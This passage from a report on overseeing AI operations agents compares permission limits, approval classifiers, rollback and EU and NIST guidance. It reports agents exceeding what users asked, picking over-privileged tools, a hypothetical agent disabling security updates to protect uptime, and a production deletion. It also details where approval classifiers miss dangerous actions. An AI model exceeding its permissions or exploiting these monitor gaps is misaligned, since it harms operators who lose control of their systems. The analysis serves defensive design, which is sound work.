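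The four excluded hosts take only 80 minutes a month. If each test host costs $100 a month, the 12 test hosts cost $1,200, and staff also have to keep them similar to production. Access requests can cause more delay than people expect. Noyan's permission system left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed. If a team gave it 100 tasks a month and each of the 23 affected tasks waited half an hour for a colleague, the delays would total 11.5 hours.

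On-call engineers notice every wait the limits cause, but nobody notices an accident that was prevented, so people look for ways around the limits.

### How inconvenience defeats protection

Suppose the agent's credential doesn't let it restart a failed service at 3 a.m. The engineer on call gives the agent their own key and plans to remove it in the morning. If they forget, the agent keeps all of the engineer's rights, and revoking the agent's own identity no longer stops it. A firewall exception made for one repair can also become permanent if nobody sets an end date.

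Anthropic found that 62% of its Claude Code users had given some form of blanket approval, by either turning off permission checks at some point or clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. The share with a standing rule allowing some shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated alternative, and some of the users' choices are sensible. The users are also programmers, and operators with production access may be more careful.

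Broad permissions are common too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Neither figure shows that inconvenience was the cause, since people also grant excess permissions because they don't know what a job needs.

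A company can learn from its workarounds if it records them. Each exception needs an owner and an end date. If three people ask for the same exception in a month, the limit is probably too tight or the approval too slow. Fixing the problem is safer than leaving each person to work around the limit.

### Two sums

In an invented example, an operator who answers 300 approval requests and spends 20 seconds on each needs 100 minutes. If the gateway groups the same commands into 15 changes and the operator spends three minutes on each, the work takes 45 minutes.

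This comparison leaves out the time lost to interruptions, which favours grouping even more. An operator who needs a minute to get back to other work after each request loses another 300 minutes with single requests but only 15 with groups. The comparison also leaves out the quality of the review. With 20 commands in each group, the operator spends nine seconds per command instead of 20, which is enough only if the commands belong together and a dry run shows their combined effect.

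The second sum concerns waiting at night. Suppose four incidents a month each last 20 minutes longer because the agent needs approval, and each minute costs $100:

*cost of waiting = 4 × 20 × $100 = $8,000 a month*

If the agent would otherwise have a 1% chance each month of taking a harmful action with nobody there, the break-even point is:

*break-even loss = $8,000 ÷ 0.01 = $800,000*

Waiting is worthwhile if a harmful action would cost more than $800,000 on average. This assumes that the person who wakes up catches every harmful action. If they catch half, the break-even loss doubles to $1.6 million. It also assumes that the agent could have fixed all four incidents alone. If it could have fixed only two, waiting costs $4,000 and the break-even loss halves.

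Averages also don't show the risk of ruin, because a loss of $800,000 could close a small company. The calculation leaves out the effect on the engineer's sleep as well.

The 1% monthly chance of a harmful action is the hardest number to obtain. A company whose agent has worked for a year without a harmful action can be 95% confident only that the monthly chance is below about 22%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the company would need 299 months, or about 25 years, without a harmful action, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

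### Free reads and narrow actions

The cheapest improvement is to require approval for writes but not for reads. If the agent has a diagnosis and a draft repair ready when the engineer opens a laptop, the extra delay might fall from 20 minutes to five. Waiting would then cost $2,000 a month, and the break-even loss would fall to $200,000.

However, the diagnosis may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that agents on the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark named the right service in 76.0% of cases but found the complete set of root causes in only 20.7%. On another benchmark, agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases. The agent should show the measurements behind its diagnosis so that the engineer can check it.

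A company can also approve some writes in advance. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. They prefer a library of such actions, each with conditions that software can check, to giving the agent a general command line. For the checkout service, the pre-approved action could look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Action | Restart the checkout service, one copy at a time |
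| Allowed when | The error rate has been above 5% for five minutes |
| Limit | One round of restarts an hour |
| Check afterwards | The error rate is below 1% within five minutes |
| If the check fails | Make no more changes and wake the engineer |

An attacker who tricks the agent into using this permission can cause at most one round of restarts an hour. The engineer can sleep through incidents that a restart fixes, but somebody should still check the log in the morning, because a service that needs restarting every night has a fault.

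### Widening permissions after a good record

Once the restarts have gone well for a few months, the team will want to let the agent do more. Zhao and colleagues describe a gradual path in which the team first tests the agent on past incidents, then lets it investigate live alerts with read-only access while people make the changes. Next the agent carries out actions that a person approves, and after that it acts alone on a small part of production. Each step needs evidence from the step before. The team should be ready to return to an earlier step, for example if people start overruling the agent more often or if the monitoring data changes.

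An agent's good record can mislead if it comes from easy work. Suppose a fleet has 100 incidents, and the agent attempts the 60 simplest and fixes 57. It has fixed 95% of the incidents it attempted but 57% of all incidents, and its record gives almost no evidence of how it would handle the other 40. Zhao and colleagues therefore want reports to give both the number of cases the agent attempted and the number it could have attempted.

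Agents cause accidents even on ordinary tasks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents, 326 of them of high or critical severity. Over 65% happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting something up. Agents probably spend much of their time on those tasks, so the figure doesn't show that the tasks are especially dangerous.

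The team should keep a separate record for each kind of action. Two hundred successful restarts are evidence that the next restart will go well, but not that a database migration will. The team should also start a new record when the model changes, even if the product keeps the same name. Frequent use of a permission shows only that the agent needs it, as Parkinson and colleagues point out. They suggest having software propose a permanent grant when an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, and propose removing permissions the agent no longer uses. Under their proposal, the owner decides in both cases.

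### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

A classifier can answer most approval requests in place of a person. The best-documented one is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic tested on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
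| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

At a 0.4% error rate, the classifier would wrongly block about one of 300 harmless requests. The agent usually finds another way after a block, so the operator would save nearly all of the 100 minutes.

The 17% is more worrying for production, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

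Vague requests like this are common in operations. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 software operations tasks that left the target, reach or risk unclear. The agents made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones, partly because it allows an agent to edit files inside its own project without a check. As a result, the classifier never checked 36.8% of the changes. Among the 160 it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous changes and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

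Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. They had run the test by April 2026, and Anthropic has since described further work on the classifier. After one round of improvements, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Operators should still expect more misses on vague tickets than on clear ones, and can reduce them by naming the exact hosts in each task.

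The unchecked file edits matter on the invented fleet if the agent's project contains the settings that a tool applies to every host. Anthropic's default rules would catch some of these cases, because they block production deployments and changes sent straight to the main copy of the code. The operator should also have the gateway check the settings before the tool applies them.

A classifier makes better decisions when it has information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that first runs the command in an isolated copy and reads a short report of the effects. In one test, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a compiled program, and the program also overwrote the source code. In another, a requested database migration also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands, but the report gave the new approver enough evidence to block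 them. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, and a task cost $0.019, compared with $0.017 without the report. The method would be harder to use for commands that act on another company's service, because there may be no copy to test them on.

### Rollback instead of prior approval

If the team can reliably undo a change, it may not need to approve the change first. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system for cloud services on this idea. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system and calculates how serious the problem is:

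*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

The *w*s are weights. STRATUS then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity. If the severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them and may try another plan. Chen and colleagues prove that an attempt run this way never leaves the system worse off if the conditions given earlier, such as exact undo, hold.

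They tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using the model GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, undoing each failure | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt, because a bad repair makes the next one harder. On a second benchmark, ITBench, the full version solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight of the 18, it relied on restarting the failing programs, which worked because the artificial faults did not survive a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix lasting faults, such as a wrong setting.

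The proof also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before STRATUS undoes a bad update and returns it to 15. Customers would experience the temporary rise, although the other agents never see it. Severity also counts only alerts, broken commitments and unhealthy machines, so a command that copied customers' details to a stranger would leave it unchanged, and the leak could not be undone. STRATUS rejects actions that it cannot reverse and replaces some deletions with moves to a backup volume, but Chen and colleagues say that their rules may miss some destructive actions and that perfect undo remains difficult.

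Suppose a successful repair saves the 20 minutes of waiting, while a failed one adds ten minutes to the outage before the agent has undone it. At $100 a minute, success saves $2,000 and failure costs $1,000, so acting first saves money on average if fewer than two thirds of the attempts fail. STRATUS's first plan failed on 11 of 13 problems, which is too many. It used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models probably choose better first plans, but a record deleted by a newer model would be just as hard to recover.

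Once the team running the invented fleet has practised rollback on the test hosts, it can rely on rollback instead of approval when the agent restores the previous version of the application. Changes to the databases should still require approval, because undoing an update may lose orders that customers have placed since.

### Making privilege a cost to the agent

An agent also causes unnecessary requests or risk when it chooses a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that mainstream agents often do this, and do it more after a tool fails temporarily. Extra training substantially reduced the problem, but prompt instructions helped only a little after such failures. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 agents in that study chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

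Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which gives the agent a budget for permissions. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each borrowed permission uses up the budget at a rate based on its power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The rate rises with repeated requests and as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as access to untrusted text and private data together with a way to send data out or change something. The agent sees these rates while it plans. When the budget runs out, a trusted service revokes the borrowed permissions.

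In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent reads some code first and then borrows write access for only six minutes, at a cost of 93 units. Borrowing both read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240. In a second example, an attacker tricks the agent into asking for one private repository after another, and the owner receives one request covering 22 repositories instead of 22 separate ones. These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, and Parkinson and colleagues don't present them as evidence that the method works.

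*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested one part of the proposal by showing agents each tool's cost without enforcing a budget. The experiment used 544 scenarios and eight models. Labels giving each tool's privilege and cost reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Tools often fail during an outage, so an operations agent would reach that point quickly. The labels take almost no effort to add, but the gateway still has to enforce the limit.

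Forbidding the combination would also make fault-finding awkward, because an agent that reads raw logs and customers' data could not then change anything in the same session. The patching agent would have less trouble, because it needs to read only an error rate.

### Automate now, or wait for better evidence?

Anthropic argues that software should handle routine approvals now, because the realistic alternative is a person who barely reads them. Besides its experiment with paid testers, it compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect different people and tasks, and the harm was graded by a model.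 The result still counts against the assumption that a human approver is always safer.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent should gain authority only after an evaluation at that level of authority has shown that systems recover and side effects are acceptable. Their audit found that neither of the two language-model systems with write access had controlled evidence from production. Benchmarks use artificial faults, so a company that relies on them may not learn how its agent handles real faults until an outage.

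Waiting has drawbacks too, and nobody can collect evidence from production if every agent is read-only. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing trials of narrow, reversible actions. Narya, the older system that prevents machine failures, went through nine production experiments with a small set of actions. A company could do something similar with the checkout restart by letting the agent act alone in every second incident and requiring approval in the others. It would then compare the two groups by how long the outages lasted and what else went wrong.

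The two positions are closer on dangerous changes than on routine ones, because Anthropic also wants people to review high-stakes changes. Anthropic's case is stronger for routine work that the team can undo, because a mistake takes minutes to fix and the saving recurs every day. When a change could destroy or expose data, the lack of production evidence is a good reason to keep a person involved, even though people make mistakes.

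### A lone administrator and a large company

A lone administrator has nobody to give a second opinion or take over at night, but waiting may also cost less. If an outage costs $1 a minute, the four incidents in the earlier calculation cost $80 a month, and the break-even loss is $8,000. An administrator whose data is worth more than that should let the agent investigate at night and leave the repair until morning. Reviewing the agent's plan after a night's sleep is the closest substitute for a second reviewer.

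Such a person can't maintain a complicated gateway and should prefer limits that a provider already offers, such as narrow tokens, delayed deletion and backups under a separate account. A classifier is useful if they would otherwise approve everything without reading it.

At a large company where an outage costs $1,000 a minute, the same four incidents cost $80,000 and the break-even loss is $8 million, so there is much more to gain from safe automation. A large company can also share the controls across teams. A gateway that takes 200 hours to build works out to two hours per team when 100 teams use it. Central settings also help. Anthropic reports that its customer Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

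A large company also gathers evidence faster. One hundred similar agents accumulate 299 months of work in about three months, but if they all use the same model and settings, one flaw could affect them all in the same week. The company should therefore give a new permission to a few agents first. It also has many more exceptions to track, and an engineer who leaves may be the only person who knows why one exists.

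## What do governments and standards bodies ask for?

Governments and standards bodies recommend most of the limits described so far, but few operations teams have a legal duty to follow them. The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet, and will cover only some operations agents when they do. NIST's catalogue of security controls binds US federal agencies and, usually through contracts, the companies that run systems for them. The guidance that six cyber security agencies published in May 2026 is not binding.

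Older laws can still apply when an AI agent does the damage. The SEC charged Knight Capital under a rule that requires brokers to block orders above preset limits. A broker that let an AI agent trade would have to obey the same rule.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 concerns AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

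- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Another article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. This is close to requiring a named operator who can stop the agent without asking for permission.

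Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. An operations agent could therefore act without approval if someone can watch and stop it. The requirement that a person be able to reverse the output may restrict such an agent more, because nobody can reverse the deletion of a volume that has no surviving copy. A cautious provider would withhold permission to delete, or delay deletions as Railway now does.

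Few operations agents are likely to be high-risk under the Act. Its high-risk list includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that adjusts those controls could be high-risk, but the agent that patches the invented company's shop almost certainly isn't. An agent that patches a water company's pressure monitors is harder to classify, because its purpose may be cybersecurity but a failed update could stop the monitoring.

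The classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. If a water company uses an agent sold for office servers as a safety component, the company takes on the provider's duties.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Until then, Article 14 is a useful guide for design, but no operations team has to comply with it.

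### What the six agencies recommend

ASD's ACSC and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also want organisations to consider whether they could simplify a repetitive task or stop doing it before they give it to an agent.

Read literally, this could rule out patching the 40 application hosts. But the agencies also want a person to approve system resets and deletions of critical records, which are hardly low-risk. They probably intend approval partly to stop agents that stray from safe work into dangerous work. They don't define "low-risk", so the operator has to decide whether attended patching with a tested rollback qualifies.

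Their advice on privilege is more specific. An organisation should limit an agent's rights to the exact resources, operations and times it needs, use credentials that expire when the job is complete, and check permission at every request. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer support system, and the agent keeps using permission decisions it stored at start-up. The same thing could happen on the invented fleet. If the gateway checked Tuesday's change record only at 22:00 and somebody cancelled the change at 22:30, the gateway would still accept the agent's requests.

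The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. This would detect a replaced program, but not a log line that an attacker planted to change what the agent does, because the agent's code stays the same.

They insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. For moderate-stakes actions they would accept the agreement of several agents, and for high-stakes actions they want a person's approval as well. Agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement could be little more reliable than one agent's opinion.

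The agencies recommend deploying an agent in stages, giving it more access and autonomy as evaluations justify it and less after failures. They don't say how many successes justify the next stage, or which results to measure. The choice of measure matters. In another of their examples, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. A team that judged the agent by uptime alone would then give it more access and autonomy.

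To ensure that agents can be stopped, they ask for live monitoring, a way to interrupt a task, and limits that cut off long-running work. They also want agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. That is a sensible default, but it works only if the agent or its software recognises the uncertainty, so it isn't a kill switch. ASD (2026) repeated the general advice in July, suggesting "mechanisms to interrupt or halt agent operations where necessary".

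### Which NIST controls already apply

NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, predates today's AI operations agents, but four of its controls apply to much of the oversight discussed here.

| Control | Requirement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Users, and programs acting for them, get only the access their tasks need | Somebody knows what each task needs |
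| Dual authorization (AC-3(2)) | Two authorised people approve the actions on the organisation's list | Both approvers are human |
| Configuration change control (CM-3) | The organisation reviews proposed changes, including their effect on security, before making them | The proposal exists before the work starts |
| Access restrictions for change (CM-5) | Only qualified and authorised people may initiate changes | A person initiates the change |

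NIST's explanation of CM-5 lists change windows among the possible restrictions. Another optional control lets an organisation limit an account to certain days or hours, which would suit Tuesday's write credential.

Dual authorization requires approval from two people, so an agent's proposal and one operator's approval are not enough. If the invented company applied this control to its four database hosts, it would need a second qualified person on Tuesday night. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second approval where safety depends on an immediate response.

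Like any change routine, CM-3 and CM-5 suit planned patching better than a repair that an agent chooses to make at 3 a.m. They also work best for software that changes only when somebody installs a new version. An agent's behaviour can change when its vendor updates the model, a colleague edits the prompt or the agent saves a note. Under CM-3, each organisation decides which changes need review. The invented company should include new models and prompts, but it can't realistically review every note.

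### What NIST is still asking

NIST has recognised that agents raise new questions about identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published in February, asked the public how to:

- set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict
- issue, update and revoke an agent's keys
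- link an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions
- prove which actions an agent took and who authorised them
- judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources

The question about combined data matters even for routine patching. A list of outdated packages on one host is of limited use to an attacker, but a list covering all 56 hosts shows where the whole fleet is weakest. Who should see the combined list is therefore a separate question from who may read each host's list.

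The concept paper asks about revoking keys but not about stopping an agent that is already running. Its proposed use cases are office work, security, and software development and deployment. The last is closest to operations, but the paper does not mention routine patching. It also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources.

NIST received more than 600 responses and has so far answered with ten principles, which Booth and three co-authors published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system that decides what the agent may do should be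 separate from the agent's own choices, and the agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions.

These principles match much of the gateway design described earlier, but Biometric Update reports that NIST does not think today's standards and technology fully meet all ten. NIST plans to build demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with working examples. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned. Searching for "SI" as well as "AI" can help find later documents, because NIST now uses the term "super intelligence".

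### Dividing the work

The developer, the deployer and the cloud platform each control part of an agent's access. The developer can limit permissions to the current task and check each tool call before it runs. The deployer has to fit those limits to its own systems, decide which requests need fresh authorisation, and avoid giving the agent excessive rights on the host. The cloud platform can provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network.

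Cursor as the developer, PocketOS as the deployer and Railway as the platform could each have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but each could also have assumed that another would. A contract for an operations agent should therefore name who limits the agent's credentials, who isolates it and who can stop it at night.

### Comparing the texts

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Six-agency guidance | NIST control catalogue | NIST identity project |
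|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, from December 2027 at the earliest | Advice | Binding on US federal agencies | Early guidance |
| Scope | No specific limit on permissions | The exact resources and operations needed | The access that assigned tasks need | Minimal access; the method is still open |
| Time | Oversight while the system is in use | Credentials that expire with the job | Change windows and account hours, both optional | Temporary access |
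| Approval | Not required for each action | A person, before high-impact actions | Review before controlled changes; two people for listed actions | A person, when the stakes rise |
| Stop | A stop button or similar, ending in a safe state | Interruption during a task | Cutting remote access within a time the organisation sets | Revocable access |

The entries in the four columns are broadly consistent, but most are goals with no test for meeting them. Least privilege is the easiest to test. The operator can remove the patching agent's permissions one at a time on a test host, and if patching and rollback still work without a permission, the agent didn't need it.

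NIST's control on cutting remote access comes closest to setting a measurable time limit for stopping an agent, but the organisation chooses the limit. A company could choose four hours and comply, even though an agent making ten changes a minute could make 2,400 more in that time. An assessor can use NIST's published assessment procedures to check that the company meets its chosen limit, but those procedures don't set a maximum.

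The EU's term "safe state" is even vaguer. Stopping a half-finished database migration at once may be less safe than letting the current step complete. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the Act, and delays in that work were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

None of the texts specifies what share of harmful requests a human approver must catch. A company whose staff did as badly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment could still truthfully report that a person approves every high-impact action.

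The six agencies admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That is fair for the agent as a whole, but a single limit is much easier to test. The operator can try to delete a dummy volume with the agent's credential and see whether the deletion fails. The company can also set its own pass mark for the kill switch and check it at every drill. For example, it could require that no new change reaches a production host more than ten seconds after the operator blocks the agent.
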